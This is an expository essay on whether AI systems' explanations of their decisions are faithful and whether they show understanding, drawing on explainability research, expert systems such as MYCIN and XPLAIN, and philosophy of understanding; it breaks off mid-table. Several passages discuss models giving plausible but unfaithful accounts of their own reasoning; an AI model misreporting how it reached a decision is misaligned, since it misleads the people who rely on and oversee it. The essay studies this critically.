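# Can AI systems explain their own decisions, and do their explanations show understanding?

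## What happens when an AI system is asked why it decided something

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a trained system gave one output and not another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such accounts themselves when a user asks for one. Computer scientists who work on explainable AI ask whether the account matches the computation that led to the output. Philosophers and cognitive scientists ask whether a system that gives good reasons understands its subject. A system could describe its own workings correctly without understanding a subject such as medicine, and the reverse is also possible.

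In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tests language models' explanations on health and other data, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose patients from short descriptions. One patient is a man between 40 and 50 who has chest pain that is not typical of heart trouble and is not brought on by exercise. His blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and resting heart trace are normal, but he has a flat ST segment, a section of the heart's electrical trace. Suppose a model answers that he has heart disease and, when his doctor asks why, replies that a flat ST segment together with chest pain points to narrowed arteries.

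### Two runs of the same network

The model is a neural network, which computes its output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The constants in this arithmetic are called weights. Developers adjust them during training until the output is close to what they want, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Software splits the patient's description into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each one into a list of numbers. In each layer, the network multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds the products and applies a non-linear function to the sums. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Descriptions of a 45-year-old man and a 65-year-old man are processed with the same weights but produce different activations. The network's final output is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the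 network again until the answer is complete.

The non-linear steps make all this hard to read. Páez explains in *Axe the X in XAI* that one can consider the effect of each input separately in a linear system, while in a non-linear system the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the others. Being twenty years older might change the output a great deal for a patient with a flat ST segment and not at all for a patient without one. The developer of a deep network can read every weight in it but lacks a translation of those numbers into reasons. Páez goes too far when he holds that nobody can verify which parameters the network is using. Many settings of the weights may fit the same training data equally well, as he points out, but the developer has the one in use saved in a file.

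Researchers have started by looking for features, which are patterns of activation that each stand for one property or thing. A medical model, for example, might have a feature that appears whenever the text describes a flat ST segment. Finding the feature shows that the model has the information. To learn whether the answer depends on a piece of information, a researcher has to change one thing, either in the input (such as the patient's age) or inside the network (the activations that make up the feature), hold everything else constant, and see whether the answer changes.

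When the doctor asks why, the software adds the question to the transcript, and the same weights process the description, the answer and the question together. No separate part of the program looks up how the diagnosis came about. The network computes probabilities for the next token as before, and its training favours the sort of text that people write after such a question. The explanation can still depend on what caused the answer. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, the computation for each new token can draw on the activations at earlier positions in the text, including those that led to the diagnosis. Whether a particular model uses those activations to explain its answer, or composes a plausible medical explanation from the description alone, can't be determined from the wording of the reply.

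The order of the explanation and the answer also matters. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied which the model wrote first. The network computes the answer from the text before it, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first.

### Records, outside methods and the model's own words

The doctor doesn't have to rely on the model's reply. Some programs, such as the old rule-based expert systems, keep a record of their steps, and that record is accurate for the steps it covers. The complete record for a neural network is its weights and activations, which in a large model are billions of numbers that no doctor can use.

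Outside methods substitute a simpler model for the network. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, collects the network's output for each and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. For the patient, LIME would give each attribute a number showing how much it counted towards or against heart disease, with the ST segment counting towards it and the normal blood pressure against it.

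SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the difference between this patient's score and the average score among the patient's attributes. An attribute's share is the average change in the score when that attribute is added, taken over every order in which the attributes could be added. Suppose that the model's score for heart disease is 0.2 on average and rises to 0.7 only when the patient is both over 40 and has a flat ST segment. Whichever of these two attributes is added later raises the score by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so SHAP gives each of them 0.25. The shares add up to the full difference of 0.5, but a reader who sees only the shares can't tell that neither attribute has an effect alone.

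Mayne and colleagues note that both methods assume a linear structure. Another limit would remain however much the methods were refined. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that an explanation that agreed completely with the original model would be equal to it, so nobody would need the original. An approximation therefore has to be wrong somewhere, but it should at least depend on the model it approximates. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites work from 2018 for this minimum requirement, under which a method that gives the same explanation after the model's weights are randomised explains nothing about the model.

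The model's self-report, its explanation in its own words, is the easiest source to use. The doctor can ask a follow-up question, and a sentence such as "age counted because the ST segment was flat" describes how two factors combined, which a list of separate shares leaves out. But the way the model produces the sentence doesn't guarantee that it is true.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

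The usual terms for this problem come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output.

Mayne and colleagues illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with two patients whose profiles differ only in age. The model gives them different diagnoses, so age affected the diagnosis, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the explanation mentioned only the ST segment and the chest pain, a cardiologist might well accept it, but it would be unfaithful, at least by omission, since the ST segment may also have affected the diagnosis. If the diagnosis had instead depended on the word "male" at the start of the description, and the model reported this, the explanation would be faithful even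 though the doctor would find it absurd.

Even if the man has heart disease and the ST segment is the sign of it, the explanation may not describe how the model reached its diagnosis. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that a model can reach a correct conclusion by reasoning that differs from the correct explanation.

The doctor's approval therefore does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanation would not need one. They also reject testing whether users make better decisions with the explanations than without them. A system could highlight random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights reflected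 how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge consults a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

Models that give more faithful explanations may also give more plausible ones. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured faithfulness by intervening on activations, had another language model grade plausibility, and found a positive correlation between the two on two sets of language tasks. The sample was small, as the paper warns. The correlation is also across models, so it might help a hospital choose between two of them, but it is little use to a doctor with one reply about one patient. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) worried that demand for friendly interfaces could make explanations more convincing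 but less faithful. They argued for this effect but did not measure it.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", and suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. A reply that names three of the four attributes behind the diagnosis is more faithful than one that names only one, and may be faithful enough for some purposes.

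### Truth, causal grounding and grasp of the domain

If the model does mention age, someone judging the reply should ask whether it is true, whether what it describes caused the decision, and whether it shows a grasp of medicine.

Changing only the patient's age will show whether age affected the diagnosis. If it did, the model's reply that it relied on age may still be true by luck. Textbooks list age as a risk factor for heart disease, so a model could write "age" about every cardiac patient and often be right, without drawing on anything that happened during the diagnosis. Researchers can test for this by altering the network so that age no longer affects the diagnosis. If the model still writes "age", its report lacks causal grounding, because the report did not change when the state it describes did.

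An explanation can be faithful and have the right cause without showing that the model understands the domain. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) discusses a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because asthmatics had received more aggressive treatment and so fewer of them died. A report that "asthma lowered the estimate" would be faithful, and the system could be designed so that the report had the right cause. But the model would still have failed to account for the effect of treatment, and a hospital that used its scores to decide whom to treat first might give asthmatics less of the care that had kept them alive. Conversely, a model can explain the ST segment impeccably even when the explanation has no bearing on its diagnosis.

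### The comparison with people

People misreport their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asking 52 passers-by which was of the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and then had to name things such as a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the target words, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the word pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

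Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions using general theories about what causes what. The best evidence for this is a study by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a job applicant's file, rated her, and reported how far five details had swayed them, including her looks and a spilled cup of coffee. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how much such details would matter. For ratings of intelligence, the raters' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the observers' guesses correlated 0.98, so the raters' accuracy does not show self-knowledge. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the raters' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The same criterion should apply when a model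 gives "age" as its reason for a decision about a cardiac patient.

This evidence has weaknesses, and Nisbett and Wilson admit several. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and the studies do not show that people could never report accurately. A later reanalysis of the job-applicant study found signs of introspective access. In April 2025 researchers at Princeton, Chicago and Berkeley published *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, in which people chose between options with several attributes and then reported how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between the reported weights and those that best fitted the choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. People seem to know a good deal about how they make choices of this kind,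 in which the attributes are plainly visible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection concerns only the process. That may answer the sceptics' objection to introspection, but a patient who asks about his diagnosis wants to know what caused the decision.

Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, said in a talk in Sydney on 22 June 2017 that people decide first and generate an explanation when someone asks, and that it may not be the true one. According to Computerworld, in *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he thought machine learning might end up working the same way, with one system trained to get an answer and another told "now it's your job to generate an explanation". Jacovi and Goldberg discuss this design, in which a separate generator learns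 from examples of explanations, and find that it favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, asked why we should not simply use the second, more explainable model if it can predict the outcome. He added that there are ways to hold people accountable for their decisions but no general agreement on how to do so for machines. David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, told Axios, in *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017), that he needed an explanation so that he could criticise it.

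The comparison justifies suspicion of fluent reasons from people and machines alike, but shoppers' mistakes about stockings are no evidence that a model's account of its diagnosis is true. Norvig himself did not want to rely on explanations. A bank that refuses a loan may cite too little collateral when the real reason was the applicant's skin colour, so he proposed looking for bias across many decisions, because it does not show up in a single one. Machines can be tested further. Anyone with access to a model can resubmit a patient's case in seconds with the age raised by ten years and nothing else changed, and the model will have no memory of the first version. Nobody can do this with a doctor and a real patient.

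## Choosing a standard of understanding

Some programs have given true accounts of their decisions without understanding why those decisions were good. The best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on severe infections and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules that specialists helped write. To reach a goal, such as identifying a bacterium, the program looked for rules with conclusions about that goal and treated each condition in those rules as a new goal. When no rule could settle a condition, the program prompted the doctor for the answer.

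### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

A doctor using MYCIN could reply to its questions by typing WHY. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, it prints Rule 37. The organism is already known to be a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen, so under this rule, if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. If she types WHY again, it prints Rule 3, which uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to see what a conclusion was based on. When she asks how the program established that the organism was gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question she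 had answered.

During the consultation, MYCIN built a tree that recorded each goal, the rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded. It answered WHY by finding the rule that had the current goal among its conditions, and HOW by finding the rules that had drawn a conclusion about the goal. It then used templates to turn these rules into English. Every rule was built from a set of about 60 building blocks, each with its own template, so a new rule needed no new text.

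In MYCIN, the same stored rule produced both the decision and the explanation, so editing the rule changed both. A language model's self-report has no such guarantee of matching the process that produced the decision. MYCIN's guarantee covered only its rules. Programmers had also written facts about the interpreter, the part of the program that selected which rules to try, into the explanation routines by hand. A later change to the interpreter could have made those explanations false. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe call MYCIN's responses an accurate description of a portion of its reasoning.

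William Clancey found how much MYCIN's explanations left out when he tried to use the program to teach medical students. MYCIN might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because someone had entered the alcoholism rule earlier. In other places the order had a good reason. For example, the program established that a patient had meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial, as a doctor working from the general to the specific would. But none of its rules stated this strategy, so MYCIN could not print it as an explanation.

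### The tetracycline rule

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* examines a MYCIN rule about a common antibiotic: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bone (a process called chelation), which blackens the child's permanent teeth. This is an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should choose another drug. MYCIN contained the age condition and the advice against tetracycline, but none of the causal steps that connect them. It could therefore print the rule but could not explain to a doctor why the rule was right.

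The rule works without the chain because the links are the same for every child. Experts leave them out too. Clancey reports that doctors often can't explain why the rules they follow are correct, or can only work out the reasons slowly. But someone who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If an infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, curing the infection matters more than avoiding stained teeth. MYCIN would still have withheld the drug unless a programmer had foreseen the case.

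It is hard to say how much of the chain a person needs to know. Each link can be broken into smaller ones, and explaining chelation soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. According to Clancey, people stop when they reach a familiar pattern, such as "this drug causes an undesirable change". But an explanation can feel familiar and be false. Medical students used the explanation "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Research has since discredited that explanation, although it still helps students remember the sign.

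### What NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN added

Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt MYCIN's rules in a new program, NEOMYCIN, which made the strategy of diagnosis explicit. In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) count 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 "metarules", which determine what to do next and contain no references to medicine. One principle is to ask a general question before a specific one, for example whether the patient takes any medication before asking about penicillin. When a doctor asks the reason for a question about recent hospital stays, NEOMYCIN prints that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking generally into the patient's past. The metarules determine which questions are asked, so this explanation is true for the same reason that MYCIN's explanations were. But the metarules had no justifications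 of their own, which Hasling and colleagues left for future work.

In *XPLAIN*, William Swartout (1983) tried to supply the missing causes. He compares an ordinary expert system to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knew the reasons for the program's steps, but the program runs correctly without them. His test case was a program that recommends doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. When a doctor asked the old version why it needed the patient's calcium level, the reply was that its top goal was to begin therapy and that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium.

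Swartout had a second program rewrite this one from two bodies of knowledge, rather than adding explanations to the original. The domain model held facts about causes. Low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles held general methods, such as looking for any finding that adds to a dangerous effect of the drug and lowering the dose if the patient has it. The second program searched the model for such findings, found low potassium and high calcium, wrote a check for each and recorded how it derived them. When a doctor asked why the new program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could use that record to describe the danger and how digitalis adds to it.

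Setting out the causes also exposed a mistake. The old program had lowered the dose for patients with myxedema, a thyroid disease, on the grounds that the disease made them more sensitive to digitalis. In the new model, myxedema failed the requirement that its effect add to the drug's. This led the developers to check the medical literature, where they found that the disease slows the excretion of digitalis and does not make patients more sensitive to it.

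Was there understanding in these programs themselves, or only in their records? NEOMYCIN's strategy was part of the working program, because it determined which questions the program asked. XPLAIN's causal model had an effect only while the automatic programmer was writing the advisor. If someone had deleted the link from calcium to the heart's rhythm, the automatic programmer would have written an advisor that never checked calcium. The finished advisor did not use the model. Its record contained the correct reasons for its code but could not change a dose, so a patient with a condition missing from the model would have been no better off than MYCIN's dying child. Swartout claimed only that explanations came "in some sense" from "an understanding of the program".

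Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that reasoned with the same causal links it printed in its explanations. When asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, it told a novice that the condition raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. It gave experts more detail, including the roles of cyclic AMP and the cells that break down bone. The program chose which links to include using complexity and importance scores that people had assigned. According to Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, some experts by 1990 wanted to separate the knowledge a system uses to explain its decisions from the knowledge it uses to make them. This would allow better explanations, but they would no longer draw on the knowledge behind the decisions, which is what made MYCIN's explanations trustworthy.

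### What philosophers require

Whether XPLAIN's automatic programmer understood anything about digitalis depends on what understanding is. Philosophers who study explanatory understanding, the grasp of why something is so, agree that it requires more than a collection of true statements, but they disagree about what else it requires.

Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), holds that a person who understands a subject grasps the explanatory and other connections within a body of information. A student could memorize every statement in the tetracycline chain and still not see that each is the reason for the next. According to Stephen Grimm, someone who grasps how things depend on one another can anticipate how a change in one would alter the others. To meet this standard, a system would have to get the consequences right when a link in the chain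 changes. For example, the patient might be thirty, with fully formed teeth, or a chemist might have altered the drug so that it no longer settles in bone. In both cases the reason for the rule no longer applies. Such questions belong on the upper rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, above questions about which things tend to occur together.

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities that people have to varying degrees. The table lists the six abilities, using the tetracycline rule as the example.

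| Ability | What a system would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Take in a pharmacist's account of the rule and answer questions about it |
| Explain it in one's own words | Describe the chain without repeating the pharmacist's sentences |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Conclude, from the harm to growing teeth, that young children should not have the drug |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Conclude that children should avoid a different drug because it damages growing cartilage |
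| Give the reason for the conclusion | Name the harm to teeth when someone asks why the rule exists |
| Give a similar reason for a similar conclusion | Explain why doctors also avoid the drug late in pregnancy, when the baby's teeth are forming |

MYCIN had none of these abilities for its tetracycline rule because it did not contain the reason for the rule. XPLAIN's automatic programmer had something like three of them for digitalis. It drew conclusions from causes, did the same for similar causes, and recorded the reasons, but it could not follow an explanation from anyone else.

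A current language model can write text that seems to show all six abilities, because medical books discuss tetracycline at length. The abilities that involve a similar case are better evidence, provided the case is new to the model. A model that explains well may also still draw the wrong conclusions, since models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine would pass any finite test of understanding that its table happened to cover. New cases make this less likely but can't rule it out, so anyone who thinks a lookup table understands nothing must consider how a system produces its answers as well as the answers themselves.

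In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt treats understanding as a matter of using a theory. He counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Clancey gives a medical case that fits this account well. A form of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, where people would normally catch it. The outbreak contradicted every rule that a program like MYCIN might have contained. Yet anyone who knew that the fungus must somehow reach the body could make sense of the news that unusual winds had carried it to the Bay Area.

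De Regt's criterion is awkward to apply to machines, because computers easily do the exact calculations that scientists find tiring. A system could meet it by predicting the direction of an effect, and identifying which details don't matter, in a problem that nobody has worked out for it. A simulation would not meet it just by returning the right number after a million steps.

None of these accounts requires a system to know how it reached its own answers.

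### The case for denial

John Searle thought that no program could understand anything just by running. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was aimed at programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one, and storms out without paying. People infer that he didn't eat it, and some researchers claimed that a program that gave the same answer understood the story.

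Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with stories and questions in Chinese, which he can't read, and a book of instructions in English. The instructions tell him which characters to send out in response to which others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. His answers are good enough that Chinese readers outside take them for a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer would do if it ran the instructions as a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese. Because he assumed nothing about how the program works, he concludes that the same holds for every program.

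Defenders of AI answered with what is known as the systems reply. They argued that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole, including the instructions and the stacks of paper, may understand Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's response is weaker than it looks. The systems reply never implied that he would come to understand Chinese, so his continued ignorance doesn't count against it. After memorising the instructions, he would have two sets of abilities with almost no connection between them. He could answer in Chinese that the man did not eat the hamburger, yet be unable to say in English what he had been asked. The two sides dispute whether the Chinese abilities amount to understanding, and Searle's report about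 his own mind can't settle that. The systems reply removes a reason for denying that the whole system understands, but it doesn't prove that the system does.

More fundamentally, Searle holds that understanding comes from the causal powers of brains, which a program does not gain by simulating them. If he is right, neither testing a program's behaviour nor inspecting the program can show that it understands. His conclusion would apply equally to a program that prescribed perfectly and one that prescribed at random, so a hospital choosing between them would need another standard.

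Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a narrower argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish the form of language, the observable marks, sounds or bytes, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. What speakers intend to communicate is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, because its training data contains only form, and form alone does not determine what expressions are about.

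Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a very clever octopus taps the line. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts and asks how to improve it. Later she writes that a bear is attacking her and that she has only some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because it can't connect "coconut" or "stick" with the objects they refer to.

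One reply rejects their definition of meaning. On a long-standing view in philosophy, understanding a word largely means mastering its connections with other words. For example, nobody has the concept of a bachelor without connecting it to "man" and "unmarried". Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that some researchers think this view suits language models especially well, because text is full of such connections. The view works better for "bachelor" than for "coconut", because recognising a coconut seems to be part of knowing the word.

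Another reply is that, even if the definition is right, form may carry more information about the world than the argument assumes. People write about the world they see, so a learner with enough text about bears and sticks might work out a good deal about how both behave. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas current chatbots have learned from a large share of everything in print and give sensible advice about bears. This is evidence against the prediction of failure, but not against the claim that the advice has no meaning for the machine.

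The argument applies only to systems that learn from form alone, and its authors accept that other kinds of data could supply what is missing. Many current models also learn from images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Whether that is enough to connect words with things depends on the particular model and its training.

### Three tiers of understanding in one model

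Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, which they find in Kvanvig, Grimm and others, that to understand something is to grasp the connections that bind its parts together. They then look for such connections inside language models, using mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. They distinguish three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding.** The model has a feature that unites the many ways in which one thing can appear. The standard example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to descriptions in different languages and to pictures. A model with this tier of understanding for tetracycline would represent the drug in the same way under its brand names and in French.
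- **State-of-the-world understanding.** The model links features in ways that match how things happen to be, such as Marie Curie and being a physicist, or tetracycline and discoloured teeth. Some links stay as training left them. Others change as the model reads, so that it can keep track of a changing situation.
- **Principled understanding.** The model has a compact mechanism that covers many facts which it would otherwise have to memorise one by one. Beckmann and Queloz connect this tier with grokking, a sudden shift during training from memorising examples to handling new ones.

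Their main example for the middle tier is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. To test whether it had only memorised games, researchers withheld from training every game that began with a particular move, about a quarter of the possible games, and it still produced legal moves in them. They also trained a small second network to read the state of each square from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they changed the activations so that a disc counted as the other colour, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

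This bears on Bender and Koller's argument, since a model that received only strings of symbols built something that matched a board it had never seen. The comparison with ordinary language is loose, however, because no amount of text determines the state of the world as completely as the moves in an Othello game determine the position. Beckmann and Queloz themselves compare the model to the fruit fly in biology, which is useful because it is simple.

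They also claim that a model which reaches a higher tier keeps its cruder mechanisms. The same network may reproduce passages from its training text, continue common word sequences and follow shallow rules of thumb on some tasks, while using an internal model of the situation on others. Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal model of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simple shortcuts work well enough when few squares are left. We therefore have to ask which mechanism produces a particular answer, rather than whether a language model understands in general. A model might work out one dose from the way the body clears the drug and repeat another from its training text, and the two replies could read equally well.

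### Is unification enough?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that connections are too easy to come by to count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection that compares the board in Othello-GPT to a jet stream in a climate model. No variable in the climate model stands for a jet stream, but a trained observer could find a jet stream in the simulated winds. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams, so, according to the objection, there is no reason to say that Othello-GPT understands the board.

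Beckmann and Queloz offer three answers. First, the state of the board is easy to read from the model if one asks which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of which are black. Second, neighbouring squares have neighbouring representations, much as on a real board. Third, the representation affects the model's moves. The second answer is the least secure, because researchers found a weaker version of the same layout in a control with random data, and Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether their model uses the layout. The third has the best evidence, but it doesn't separate the game-playing model from a climate model as cleanly as they suggest. An effect on the moves shows that the representation is part of the model's mechanism, but the winds in a climate model are part of its mechanism too, since shifting the simulated jet stream would move the simulated rain.

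Treating unification as sufficient has a further problem. A connection can be compact, causally active and wrong about what explains what, like the pneumonia model's link between asthma and low risk. Even a true connection may not specify which fact explains the other. A model could learn that discoloured teeth and childhood tetracycline go together and infer either from the other, without representing that the tetracycline explains the discolouration and not the reverse.

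Beckmann and Queloz could accept much of this, since they say that the most important connections are often explanatory. But then the internal evidence has to show that the model treats causes differently from mere correlates, and neither a feature nor a readable board does. Their framework is more useful for finding out whether a model has the materials for understanding than for deciding whether it has put them together correctly. Deciding that still requires Grimm's changed conditions or Hills's similar cases.

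### Matching the standard to the purpose

No single standard suits everyone who relies on an answer. A pharmacy that wants to catch tetracycline prescriptions for small children needs only the rule, a test of how often the system applies it correctly, and a record that an inspector can read. The system doesn't have to understand the rule, so MYCIN would be adequate. A hospital that lets the same system suggest exceptions needs much more, because whether an exception is justified depends on the reasons for the rule.

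| Purpose | Suitable standard | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Applying known rules to routine cases | Reliability, without understanding | Error rates on similar cases and an accurate record of the rules used |
| Teaching students or answering patients' questions | Hills's abilities | Correct answers to follow-up questions and to similar cases that the model is unlikely to have seen |
| Handling unusual cases and exceptions | Grimm's grasp of dependence | Correct changes in both the decision and the explanation when one relevant condition changes |
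| Helping with research | De Regt's use of a theory | Predictions about unsolved problems that later turn out to be right |
| Judging how far good results will carry over to new cases | The three tiers of Beckmann and Queloz | Experiments that find the mechanism behind an answer and alter it |

The easiest of these checks need only questions and answers, and a doctor can try some of them herself. She could ask what the model would recommend if the child were fifteen, or if every other drug had failed, and see whether the recommendation changes when the reasons for it change. Inspecting the mechanism requires specialists with access to the model's weights. It is worth the effort when nobody can test enough of the cases the model will be used for, since success on the tested cases may come from shortcuts that fail on others.

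Searle's standard is not in the table because none of this evidence would satisfy it. His standard concerns whether a machine has a mind, and a hospital can decide whether to let a model recommend antibiotics without settling that question.

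## Telling learning from parameter tuning

Some critics would say that none of these standards applies to a neural network, because a network has learned nothing that it could understand. In their view, training is only parameter tuning, in which a program adjusts the numbers in a system of fixed form to reduce its error on given examples. If they are right, the only answer to "why did it decide that?" is that those numbers produced that output.

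### One step of training

Suppose a programmer wants to predict how long a kettle takes to boil. Her model multiplies the number of litres by a single weight, which starts at 3. In the first example, two litres took 10 minutes. The model predicts 6 minutes, so its loss, which in this case is the square of the error, is 16. Training then applies the update rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

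The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Here it is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so a larger weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The model now predicts 7.6 minutes, and the loss falls to 5.76. After more steps, the weight settles near 5 minutes per litre.

The programmer decided that time should be proportional to volume, picked the examples and defined the error. The program calculated one number. It contains nothing about heat or water, and the same procedure would have fitted prices just as well. A language model has billions of weights, but training adjusts each of them by some version of this rule, and critics see no reason why many such steps should add up to learning when one does not. Engineers have used the word "learning" more loosely. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) describes "parameter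 learning" in control systems, where the engineer chooses the structure and statistical procedures then tune its performance.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's checkers program for the IBM 704 is an early and clear case of tuning. As Samuel explains in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position. The score was a sum of terms, such as the advantage in pieces, each multiplied by a coefficient. The program then worked backwards from the scores, assuming the opponent would always pick the move that was worst for the program.

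Samuel supplied the terms, in a list he described as redundant and incomplete, and left the program to find most of the signs and sizes of the coefficients. But he fixed the sign for piece advantage himself, because with the opposite sign the program would have learned to get better at "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. He reported that after 8 to 10 hours of play, a program of this kind could play better than the person who wrote it.

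Samuel wrote that the program's behaviour would count as learning in people or animals, but he did not take up the philosophical question. The computer scientist Paul Scott argued in *Learning* (1983) that descriptions of the program as "adjusting coefficients in a polynomial" missed what it had acquired. He read the polynomial as a model of how the opponent played. This would explain why, after games against weak players, the program got better at beating weak players and worse at beating strong ones.

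Unlike Samuel's program, a deep network is not given a list of terms. Its developers fix the layers and the arithmetic, but training determines what the activations in the middle of the network stand for, if they stand for anything.

### What should count as learning

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, defined learning in 1983 as any change that lets a system do better when it repeats the same task or does a similar one. The kettle model meets this definition, but so does a razor with a new blade, as Scott pointed out, and nobody would say the razor had learned anything. The definition also excludes some clear cases of learning. When Scott told his readers that he was born on a Tuesday, they learned something that was unlikely to improve their performance on any task.

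One way to exclude the razor is to require a change in what the system knows. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich separates systems whose knowledge changes from those that only become more efficient. The line between the two is less sharp than it seems, because a gain in efficiency can change what a system does. Samuel's program also learned by rote, storing positions with the scores it had computed for them. It could have computed each score again, but the time it saved let it look further ahead and choose moves it would otherwise have missed.

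Scott proposed that a system learns when it builds a representation of its past interactions with its environment that it can later retrieve and interpret. Machine learning engineers usually require only that the system succeed on cases that were not in its training data. Others set stricter criteria, such as forming representations nobody gave it, using what it acquired for new purposes, or having a model of what causes what. The two simple programs meet only the weaker criteria.

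| Criterion | Kettle model | Samuel's program |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance | Yes | Yes, against players like those it practised on |
| Success on unseen cases | Yes, for other volumes of water | Yes, for new positions |
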